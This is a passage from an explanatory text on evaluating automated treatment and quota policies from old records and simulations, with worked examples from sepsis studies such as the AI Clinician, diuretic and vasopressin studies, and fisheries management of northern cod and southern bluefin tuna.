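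Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether an early measure can be trusted. An overseer who approves a controller on early evidence can keep a randomly chosen group under the old policy and continue tracking outcomes under both policies. CAST's organisers could stop the drugs after ten months because they had a placebo group and were tracking deaths as well as heart rhythm.

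## Sepsis treatment policies judged from old hospital records

Old hospital records already include the final outcome, so researchers don't need an early measure. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how many patients would have survived under a new policy. Researchers have argued for years about how far to trust such estimates, often when evaluating policies for treating sepsis.

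Sepsis can make blood pressure fall so low that organs fail. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors still debate the right balance between the two, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published the AI Clinician, a learned policy for choosing doses of fluids and vasopressors. They used the records of about 100,000 intensive-care patients, according to Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The policy's main critics, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), describe the method in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigns every step to one of 750 states,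 based on existing illnesses and measurements such as heart rate. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.

The program estimated from the records how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each action. It then used these probabilities to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Where the 90-day result was missing, the program used whether the patient died in hospital.

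Jeter and colleagues objected that a program rewarded only for survival might never learn that low blood pressure calls for vasopressors. In reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the developers chose survival because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can still make patients more likely to die later.

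The makers also checked the table by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with a real mortality of 22.5%. This shows that the table reproduces the results of the treatment it was fitted to, but not that it is right about other doses. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors for more patients, mostly at low doses. To estimate the effect of these changes, the makers reweighted the recorded patients.

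### Reweighting old records

The method is called importance sampling. Suppose that doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of 100 similar patients, and a new policy would give it to 60. Each treated patient in the records then has to stand for three, and each untreated patient for half a patient, since 40/80 = 0.5. If 15 of the 20 treated patients and 48 of the 80 untreated ones survived, the estimate for the new policy is

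(15 × 3 + 48 × 0.5)/100 = 69%,

compared with 63% under the doctors.

With a series of decisions, the probability of a patient's whole history is a product. It alternates between the probability of each dose, which depends on the policy, and the probability of the patient's response, which depends only on the patient's state and the dose. Dividing the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy cancels every response and leaves the patient's importance weight:

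w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_doc(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_doc(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is each patient's final reward.

The cancellation removes the need for a model of how sepsis responds to treatment. However, the records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival, and doctors must sometimes have taken each action that the new policy might take.

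### When a few patients decide the answer

Each patient's weight is the product of the ratios from every step, so it can become very large. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the doctors to take each recorded action, the patient's weight after 18 steps, or three days, is 1.5¹⁸, about 1,478. If the policy is 0.8 times as likely to take each action recorded for a second patient, that patient's weight is about 0.018 after the same number of steps. The first patient counts about 82,000 times as much as the second.

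Suppose that one patient in a thousand has a weight of 1,478, the other 999 have a weight of 1, and three quarters of those 999 survive. If the heavily weighted patient also survives, the basic formula gives a survival rate of 223%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wR / Σ w.

The estimate is now 90% if that one patient lives and 30% if that patient dies. The formula is somewhat biased in small samples, but it approaches the right answer as the number of patients grows.

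The effective sample size measures how much evidence remains after weighting:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same. In the example it is 2.8, so a thousand records provide about as much evidence as three equally weighted ones.

An estimate based on real hospital records can rest on very few patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's makers, tested a learned sepsis policy on the records of 3,855 patients in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The policy always chose a single action in each state, so a patient counted toward the estimate only if the doctors had made the same choice at every step. On average, only 25 patients counted. They were hardly typical, since their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13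 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The problem is just as bad in a much larger set of records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients. The largest weight was 980 trillion, and the effective sample size was 93.6.

A long feedback lag makes this worse because the weight must cover every decision made before the outcome. If a controller got a meaningful result after each decision, analysts could judge each one with a weight of about 1.5, but when survival is the only result, they have to multiply the weights for all 18 decisions.

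### Estimators that rely on a model

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, it averages

predicted outcome under the new policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the action taken).

Suppose a model predicts 80% survival with the vasopressor and 60% without it. If 60 of the 100 patients had received the drug, predicted survival would be 72%. But the 20 patients who actually received it did five points worse than predicted. With a weight of three each, they lower the estimate by three points to 69%, matching the importance sampling estimate. This combined estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. It is also less noisy than importance sampling when the model is good, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning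 in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the combined estimate still depends on the effective sample size.

Fitted Q evaluation does without importance weights. It trains a neural network to predict the total future reward of each action, assuming that the new policy makes all later decisions. The network is repeatedly adjusted towards

r + γQ(s′, π_new(s′)),

where r is the reward at this step, s′ is the patient's next state and γ is the discount factor. This resembles the Q-learning rule for crop policies, except that it uses the new policy's next action instead of the best one. The estimates vary much less, but the network has to guess what would happen after actions that doctors rarely took.

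The choice of estimator can change the conclusion. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator, their learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors, but the advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no model. The first estimator's model greatly overestimated the learned policy's score, putting it at about 70 points. Even a policy under which every patient survived would have scored only about 50 at the usual length of stay.

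### The case against the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's makers built 500 versions of the model. Jeter and colleagues noticed in the published results that, in most versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues also found that a policy of never treating anyone could receive the highest score.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy includes only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They argued that this can't explain the AI Clinician's own score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. Their reply rules out the simplest version of the problem, but the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice may still have been unusual in other ways. The researchers could have checked this by comparing those patients' severity of illness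 and length of stay with everyone else's.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the evaluation barely penalized the AI Clinician for hard cases. If a patient died despite good care and the policy would have acted differently, the death counted against the doctors but hardly at all against the policy. Komorowski and colleagues answered that such records provide little evidence about either the doctors or the policy, whichever was right. Their answer is sound for a very large set of records, because other patients with similar illnesses would make up for the missing ones. With 25 usable patients, there may be no similar patients to do so.

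A more basic difficulty is hidden confounding, in which something missing from the records affects both treatment and survival. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that half of them are deteriorating. With or without the drug, 40% of the deteriorating patients and 10% of the others will die. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the deteriorating patients and 20% of the others.

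| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| Untreated | 500 | 80 | 16% |

A program trained on these records will wrongly treat the drug as a cause of death. Importance sampling will then give an estimate that withholding the drug would reduce mortality from 25% to 16%, when mortality would actually stay at 25%. The effective sample size won't reveal the error, because 500 looks adequate.

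Learned policies can also make the opposite error and favor treatments with little evidence behind them. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the policy recommended an option that doctors had hardly ever tried.

The AI Clinician could recommend only actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action. This restriction makes a bizarre dose less likely, but it does little to make the evaluation more reliable, because the evaluation depends on whole sequences of treatment decisions. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at every step, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive treatment that matched it for 18 steps.

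Critics also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within four hours, so the record for that step may show normal pressure and a dose of the drug. The program may then learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. But shorter steps would make the evaluation harder. Hourly steps would mean 72 decisions over three days, and if the ratio stayed at 1.5, one patient's weight would be nearly five trillion.

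The definition of a state also depends partly on chance. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients' measurements into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on just 26% of treatment choices. An overseer who saw only one of these policies would not know that its recommendations depended so much on the starting point.

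Some researchers had argued more simply that patients did best when their doctors' doses were closest to the learned policy's. The AI Clinician's makers published a graph showing this pattern. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone, and got the same reassuring U-shaped curve both times. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear right.

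Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the AI Clinician was less convincing. They used hourly steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their results describe a different policy. Komorowski and colleagues pointed this out and also accepted that the AI Clinician was far from ready to recommend doses to real patients.

### What a mortality of 11.87% counts

Later studies still report large gains. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a sepsis policy using a method meant to separate good clinical decisions from bad ones before learning from them. They report an estimated mortality of 11.87% for the policy and 21.36% for doctors, with effective sample sizes of 860 and 37,915 respectively.

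These sample sizes are measured in four-hour treatment steps. The test set contained about 3,100 patients with roughly 12 steps each, so 860 steps is equivalent to the treatment of about 70 patients.

The mortality figure is even easier to misread. Perera and colleagues grouped recorded patients by expected return, the total reward predicted for each patient, and calculated the share of each group that had died. All these patients had received the treatment their doctors chose. Patients who arrive in good condition have a high expected return and usually survive, whichever policy is being tested. The 11.87% is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if doctors followed the policy.

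The same study's results for rival policies add to the doubt. Here the return is an importance-sampling estimate, and a higher return is better.

| Policy | Estimated return | Estimated mortality | Effective sample size (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.40 | 21.36% | 37,915 |
| Smart Imitator | 20.40 | 11.87% | 860 |
| NFQ | 12.80 | 16.04% | 80 |
| IC-GAIL | 7.44 | 18.25% | 251 |
| POfD | 3.85 | 18.63% | 91 |
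| D3QN | 3.47 | 14.76% | 1,266 |
| ACIL | 0.83 | 17.29% | 545 |

Four of the five rival policies have a lower return than the doctors but also a lower mortality, so at least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to survival.

### Steroid doses and an implausible score

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, published by Zhang, Liang and colleagues in August 2026, describes a policy for daily steroid doses. Doctors disagree about steroids in sepsis because the drugs calm inflammation but can also weaken the body's defences. The policy was trained on the records of 3,070 patients and recommended steroids less often than doctors had given them. On the first day in intensive care, it recommended them for 55% of patients, while doctors had given them to 63%. In a second database, the figures were 22% and 47%.

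Fitted Q evaluation estimated an average return of 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the doctors, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. But the doctors' score looks too high. Survival scored 1 point and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the average should be about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding small daily bonuses for improvements in organ function and blood sugar, worth at most 0.15 a day for seven days. Even if every patient had received the maximum bonus every day, the average would have been only 1.28.

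The network is overestimating returns, unless the scores use a different scale from the published reward. It might overestimate both policies equally and still rank them correctly, but the narrow confidence intervals are not evidence of that, because they reflect variation between patients and exclude errors the network makes for every patient.

Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids. The policy mainly recommends using steroids less, but its training data included no patients whose doctors had avoided them completely.

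### A stricter procedure for diuretics

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show how much a careful procedure can improve the evidence. They studied diuretics, which remove excess fluid through the kidneys, in patients who needed oxygen when they came to a Michigan hospital. The policy made one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days, so evaluating it meant multiplying far fewer ratios than in the sepsis studies.

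They developed the policy using records of hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and kept the 2019 records for the final test. They divided the earlier records into training and validation sets in ten ways, and chose the settings, including the definition of a patient's state, that worked well across all ten. They rejected any policy whose effective sample size was below 10% of the validation set. If the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference in a state, the policy left the choice to the doctors.

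The final policy deferred to doctors in 36 of its 60 states and recommended their most common choice in another 22. It disagreed with the majority in only two, where it always gave diuretics and doctors did so about a third of the time. Because the policy stayed so close to existing practice, much more of the evidence survived the weighting:

| Study | Records | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
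| Stroke (*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*) | 44,894 patients | 93.6 | 0.2% |
| Sepsis (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 patients | 25 | 0.6% |
| Sepsis (Perera and colleagues) | 37,915 treatment steps | 860 | 2.3% |
| Diuretics (Lee and colleagues) | 6,805 hospital stays | 3,168 | 47% |

(Gottesman and colleagues counted every patient with any weight at all, so by the usual formula their figure would be lower still, or at best the same.)

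Estimated mortality in the 2019 records would have fallen modestly, from 6.2% to 5.7%, or about 35 fewer deaths. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.03 percentage points to a fall of 1.05, so it barely includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, and the confidence interval for that fall excludes zero.

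Lee and colleagues then tested the procedure with parts removed. When the policy no longer deferred to doctors, no version reached the 10% minimum. With deferral but only a single split of the data and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors'. A team that skipped these steps could easily have published a harmful policy without knowing it.

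The drawback of this safety is that old records provide the most evidence about policies that resemble what doctors already do, and those policies have the least room to improve on it. Hidden confounding also remains possible, since doctors may have withheld diuretics in the two disputed states for reasons that aren't in the records.

### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, also examined only one decision, when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock. These patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin as a second. Current guidelines suggest adding it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

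Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas their doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the doctors).

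Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy, both on the overall reward and on deaths alone. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). If the same reduction applied overall, mortality would fall from about 41% to about 36%.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested this result more thoroughly than most earlier results had been tested. They repeated the analysis with an outcome the policy shouldn't affect, whether death fell in an odd or even hour, and found no clear association. They also calculated that, to explain the whole benefit, a hidden confounder would need to be associated with both matching the policy and survival by a ratio of about 1.46, which isn't very strong. For example, an attentive, experienced team might start vasopressin sooner and also do many other things that keep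 patients alive.

Some results depended on the researchers' choices. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. It also weakened when they lowered the hourly discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, but this is less worrying because a death 120 hours away then counts for only 0.2% of its full value, so the policy was optimized for a different goal.

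The reward combined survival with early measures, including the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a policy could earn some reward for giving vasopressin even if no more patients survived.

*ABC'S of AI* cites pooled results from randomised trials in which drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. It calls the larger benefit in OVISS a reason for caution. The trials mostly tested whether to use vasopressin rather than the best time to start it, so they don't contradict OVISS, but they do make a large effect less likely.

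### Tests on doctors and patients

Researchers evaluated all the policies above on records of patients whom doctors had already treated. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the AI Clinician's team planned to try it in UK hospitals, but the published evidence for it came from old records. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their policy needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

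*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that comes close to testing the advice from OVISS. Hospitals in the trial start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4. Better patient outcomes at the lower threshold would support starting earlier, but they would not show that timing vasopressin by a learned policy works better than using a fixed threshold.

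*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also reports a randomised test, using written cases, of how doctors respond to a learned policy's advice. The researchers first evaluated the AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Estimates from weighted importance sampling were better for the AI than for the doctors overall. In complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, the estimates were better for the doctors, although that difference could be due to chance. An overseer who saw only the overall result would have expected the AI to help most in these complex cases, where its advice was weakest.

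228 intensive-care doctors each chose treatments for up to six complex cases, and a panel of five experts had already rated every option. Doctors working without the AI made the best choice 47% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56% of the time, though this improvement could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have made the best choice only 32% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar treatment, which was often better.

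Off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if everyone followed the policy. In a hospital, doctors would sometimes adjust or ignore its advice, so the results could be better or worse than the estimate. The experiment also measured agreement with experts, which is itself an early measure, and no patient's survival depended on the answers.

For some policies, a trial that measures mortality is feasible. The two disputed states in the diuretic study are a good place to start because doctors already disagree about them. Confirming a fall in mortality from 3.8% to 2.2% would take about 1,800 hospital stays per group, by the usual formula for comparing percentages. The Michigan hospital had 2,152 such stays in 2019, so it could recruit enough patients in about 20 months.

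## Fishing quotas set by rules tested in simulation

The Michigan hospital could test its diuretic policy on patients because thousands of similar ones arrive every year. A fishing commission has only one stock of each kind, so it can't manage half the fish under a new policy and half under the old one. It also waits longer for results. If it sets the quota for a slow-growing species too high, the shortage of breeding adults may not appear for a decade.

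Fisheries scientists deal with this by writing the policy as a formula, called a harvest control rule, and testing it on simulated fish before anyone adopts it. The rule converts measurements of the stock into a quota, the total weight of fish that the fleet may land. Most of these rules involve no AI, but they are automatic controllers, and governments have relied on some of them for more than a decade.

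### Testing a rule on simulated fish

The test is known as management strategy evaluation, and it has five steps:

1. Scientists build several operating models. Each is a simulator of the stock with different assumptions, such as how fast the fish breed.
2. The program simulates a survey of the stock, including realistic errors.
3. It applies the harvest rule to the survey result, without using the true size of the stock.
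4. The simulated fleet takes its catch, the remaining fish grow and breed, and the cycle repeats for several decades.
5. Scientists score the rule on measures that everyone agreed beforehand, such as the average catch and the chance that the stock falls too low.

Suppose a rule allows no fishing when the survey finds less than 40,000 tonnes. At 80,000 tonnes or more, the fleet may take 20% of the surveyed stock. In between, the share rises in a straight line:

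share = 20% × (survey − 40,000)/40,000.

A survey result of 60,000 tonnes gives a share of 10% and a quota of 6,000 tonnes. If there are only 48,000 tonnes of fish, the survey is 25% too high. An accurate survey would have given a share of 4% and a quota of 1,920 tonnes, so a 25% error more than triples the quota.

The rule runs again every year, though, and a simulation can show whether later quotas make up for the error. Take an operating model of an unproductive stock, where

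yearly growth = 0.1 × stock × (1 − stock/200,000).

| Survey result | First quota (tonnes) | Stock in the long run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 1,920 | 54,500 |
| Always 25% too high | 6,000 | 42,100 |
| Always 60,000, whatever the true stock | 6,000 | None left after 14 years |

The survey that is always 25% too high leaves fewer fish but doesn't destroy the stock, because its result still falls when the stock does, which lowers the quota. In the last row, the quota stays at 6,000 tonnes even though this stock can never grow by more than 5,000 tonnes a year. A steady error is therefore much less dangerous than a measurement that doesn't respond to the stock.

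A full evaluation would repeat this under other operating models. For instance, if the growth factor is 0.4 instead of 0.1 and the survey reads 25% too high, 75,000 tonnes of fish are left.

### How the decline of northern cod stayed hidden

The last row resembles what happened to the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. In the 1980s, the Canadian government aimed to let the fleet take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Its scientists estimated the stock from research surveys and commercial trawlers' catch rates (cod caught per hour of fishing).

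The trawlers' catch rates were a poor guide to the number of cod. Crews were getting better equipment and learning where the fish gathered. As cod became scarcer, the rest also crowded into dense schools that trawlers could still find. The research surveys covered the whole area, but their results varied widely from year to year, and a very high result in 1986 made the stock look healthy. Inshore fishers, whose traps couldn't follow the fish, had complained of falling catches for years, but officials could attribute the smaller catches to cold water keeping the cod away from the coast.

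Delayed feedback prolonged the mistake. Scientists can estimate how many cod were alive in a past year by adding up how many of them the fleet caught later, so the estimate for any year improves as more of those fish are caught. By 1989, they could see that the stock was much smaller than they had believed and that the fleet had been taking at least twice the intended share.

Returning to the intended share would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000, down from 266,000 the year before. It closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and ended the moratorium only in 2024. Researchers still disagree about how much cold water and natural deaths contributed to the final collapse.

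Management strategy evaluation can simulate a fishery where catch rates stay high while the fish disappear, so scientists can reject a quota rule that fails there. Agreeing on the rule in advance also makes it harder for a government to cut the quota only slightly after bad news.

### The southern bluefin tuna rule

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a harvest rule called the Bali Procedure in 2011 after its members, by its own account, could not agree on the state of the stock, how to assess it, or how to turn scientific advice into a quota. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the first comprehensively tested rule for an internationally managed tuna stock. The rule relied on an aerial survey of young tuna that later ended, so in 2019 the commission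 replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure.

The Cape Town Procedure sets a quota every three years from three kinds of data. One is an estimate of the number of two-year-old tuna. Staff take tissue samples from thousands of them and release the fish alive. A year later, they sample three-year-olds from the catch and look for matching DNA. With T fish tagged, S sampled from the catch and R matches, the estimated number is

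N = T × S/R.

For 2017, this gives 6,480 × 11,932/67, or about 1.15 million fish. The relative error is roughly 1/√R, which is 12% for 67 matches. The 2023 estimate relied on only 14 matches, so its error is about 27%.

Scientists estimate the size of the breeding stock from family relationships. When there are fewer adults, a young tuna and an adult picked at random are more likely to be offspring and parent. By 2025, scientists had found 119 parent-offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons. They also look for half-siblings among the young fish.

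The remaining input is the catch rate of Japanese longline vessels, a kind of data that helped mislead scientists about northern cod.

### How the rule set the quota for 2027–2029

In simplified form, the rule is

new quota = old quota × (1 + C + K) × G,

where C depends on the catch rate, K on the trend in breeding adults, and G on the number of two-year-olds. Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, show the calculation:

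- The average number of two-year-olds was 1.83 million. Anything between 1 and 2.6 million leaves the quota unchanged, so G = 1.
- The catch-rate index averaged 1.99 over four years, above the upper threshold of 1.42. The formula gives C = 0.9 × (1.99/1.42 − 1) = 0.361.
- The number of breeding adults was growing slightly faster than required, so K = 0.008.

The old quota was 20,647 tonnes, and the formula gave an increase of 7,634 tonnes. But the rule limits any change to 3,000 tonnes, so the new quota was 23,647 tonnes.

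The catch rate accounts for nearly all of this increase. If the index had been between the thresholds, the quota would have risen by only about 170 tonnes. The limit offers some protection against errors in the index, but the quota would still have risen by the full 3,000 tonnes even if the average had been 18% lower.

The same limit applies to cuts. If the average number of two-year-olds fell to 700,000, with the other terms at zero, the formula would give a 41% cut, or about 9,800 tonnes from a quota of 23,647. The rule could cut only 3,000 tonnes every three years. The data are also old by the time the quota period ends. The youngest fish in the 2025 calculation were two years old in 2023 and will be eight by then.

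### What the simulations tested

Hillary, Preece and Davies (2019), in *Performance of a revised candidate MP using all 3 input data sources*, tested a late version of the rule. Its target was a 50% chance of returning the stock to 30% of its unfished level by 2035. They measured the stock by total reproductive output, which gives older fish more weight because they breed more successfully. Besides the main set of operating models, they tried several less favourable assumptions:

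| Assumption | Median stock in 2035 (share of unfished level) |
|---|---|
| Main set of models | 30% |
| A high count of young fish in 2016 left out | 28% |
| Japanese fleet 25% more efficient since 2008 | 27% |
| Half as many young fish for five years | 24% |
| Half as many young fish, and the 2016 count left out | 21% |

The rule did worst when the catch-rate index was based on the assumption that areas where nobody fished contained no tuna. In that case, the simulated stock started below 10% of its unfished level and missed its targets by a wide margin, although it nearly tripled by 2050.

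Another test used catch rates that change more slowly than the stock. The tuna did slightly better than under the main assumptions, because such catch rates underestimate the recovery of a growing stock and keep quotas low. This result is reassuring only while the tuna continue to recover, since the same catch rates would underestimate a decline, as happened with northern cod.

The performance measures also led to a change in the design. An earlier version tended to raise the quota twice and then cut it, a pattern the commission had said it wanted to avoid. This happened because a few large generations of young fish made catch rates rise and then fall. Hillary and colleagues replaced the trend in catch rates with fixed thresholds, and the chance of two rises followed by a cut fell to 2%.

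### The record since 2011

CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* reports that the spawning stock recovered from about 5% of its original level in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. Part of that fourfold rise may come from a change of measure. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) gives a low point of 10% in 2009, measured by total reproductive output, so by that measure the stock had doubled by 2020. It reached 23% in the 2023 assessment and 28% in the 2026 one. CCSBT now expects to meet the 2035 target by 2028.

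Nobody can say how much of the recovery is due to the rule, because there was no second stock under the old system for comparison. A fixed low quota might also have worked, and some generations of young fish were unusually numerous. The stock has done at least as well as scientists predicted in a forecast published in 2019, which is more persuasive evidence for the rule. Fleets also complied, with reported catches below the quota every year from 2017 to 2024.

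### When the real stock leaves the tested range

A simulation provides evidence about a rule only in the conditions it covers. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* therefore sets out a procedure for "exceptional circumstances". Every year, CCSBT's scientific committee compares new measurements with the range the operating models predicted. Possible triggers include a catch rate or count of young fish outside the 95% range, missing data, catches above the quota, and new knowledge about the fish that would change the models.

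The committee decides whether circumstances are exceptional and how serious they are, then advises the commission, where the member governments decide what to do. If the rule's quota might be too high, the guidelines treat it as an upper limit and call for a cut of at least x%, where x comes from an urgent new stock assessment. In a crisis, the governments would therefore again negotiate over a stock assessment, the approach that failed before 2011.

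Quotas for Atlantic bluefin tuna are set in a similar way. Under the fishery commission's regulations (ICCAT, 2023), the result of the simulation-tested rule becomes the quota unless scientists find exceptional circumstances in their annual check.

The southern bluefin committee has found exceptional circumstances several times, but it never recommended a different quota in the cases that CCSBT describes. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young tuna, at the edge of the predicted range. The committee asked for more analysis but left the quota alone because the Bali Procedure had done well in simulations with few young fish.

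Two teams of scientists disagreed about whether the latest catch-rate figure was exceptional. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A check of operating model predictions from the viewpoint of implementation*, found that it was barely within the 95% range and concluded that nothing exceptional had happened. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, judged it to be on or over the edge of that range. The comparison was rough because the range had been calculated for an older version of the catch-rate index.

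Preece and colleagues also explained why the figure might be misleading. The Japanese fleet now fishes in fewer places, and the statistical model predicts high catch rates in areas where no vessel went. The fleet may also be keeping more small fish. A separate survey, which uses fishing lines trailed behind a boat to catch young tuna, has found low numbers since 2017.

The committee did agree that another problem was exceptional. The commission had cut funding for tagging two-year-old fish, so the rule would no longer run on the kind of data used to test it. The committee asked for the programme to be restored but did not change its quota advice. A farm or hospital could make the same mistake by removing a sensor that a tested controller depends on.

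A year later, the catch rate for 2025 was high enough for the committee to declare exceptional circumstances. According to CCSBT, the committee judged the risk to the stock to be low because catch rates were rising, and left the quota unchanged. That reasoning would have been unsafe for northern cod, but it is more defensible here because DNA evidence, which doesn't depend on how easily vessels find fish, also points to a recovery. The value of such independent evidence is also a good reason to restore the tagging programme.

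The triggers shouldn't switch the rule off automatically, because some alarms will be due to chance. If the committee checks three independent measurements a year, each against its 95% range, at least one will fall outside its range in about 14% of years, even if the models are right.

### Quotas chosen by reinforcement learning

Management strategy evaluation can compare only rules that somebody has thought of. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* that reinforcement learning could find better ones.

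An earlier study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021), trained a neural network to set quotas in a simple model of one fish stock, without giving it the equations. The best policy for this model was already known to be to stop fishing below a certain stock size and catch all of the surplus above it. Over 100 simulated runs, the network's total catch was indistinguishable from the best possible. Its quotas were furthest from the best ones when the stock was very large, which rarely happened in the simulations.

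Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the network the estimated stock of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The network recommended quotas much lower than the actual catches and would eventually have closed the fishery. Nobody knows whether the hake would have recovered. The simple policy also stops fishing when the stock is low, so the example doesn't show that managers needed a neural network.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a harder problem, based on walleye (a freshwater fish) in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. In their model, about one year in 40 produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. They compared simple rules with neural networks trained on six million simulated years. The scores are averages over 500 simulated runs, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

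| Policy | Total catch | Steady catches | Large fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, standard settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, stock size only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The precautionary rule has the same shape as the worked example above, with three adjustable numbers. Optimising those numbers raised the total catch by 11%, and neither network did better. When anglers valued only large fish, the network that was also given the average weight scored 32% more than the best simple rule. It stopped fishing after a very good year for young fish, then allowed intense fishing about 8 to 15 years later, when those fish had grown.

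Much of that advantage probably comes from the extra measurement. The network given only the stock size scored slightly lower than the policy of taking the same share every year. None of the simple rules used average weight, so the experiment can't show whether a rule such as "don't fish while the average fish is small" would have done as well.

### Learned quotas when the model is wrong

These comparisons tested each network in the same model that had trained it, so they provide little evidence about how it would perform if that model were wrong. The strategy of waiting for large walleye seems particularly sensitive to such errors. If 90% of the young fish survive each year, 35% are still alive after ten years. If the true figure is 80%, only 11% are left, and the anglers have given up years of fishing for few large fish. Training on many versions of the simulator, as with crop policies,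 might produce a more cautious strategy.

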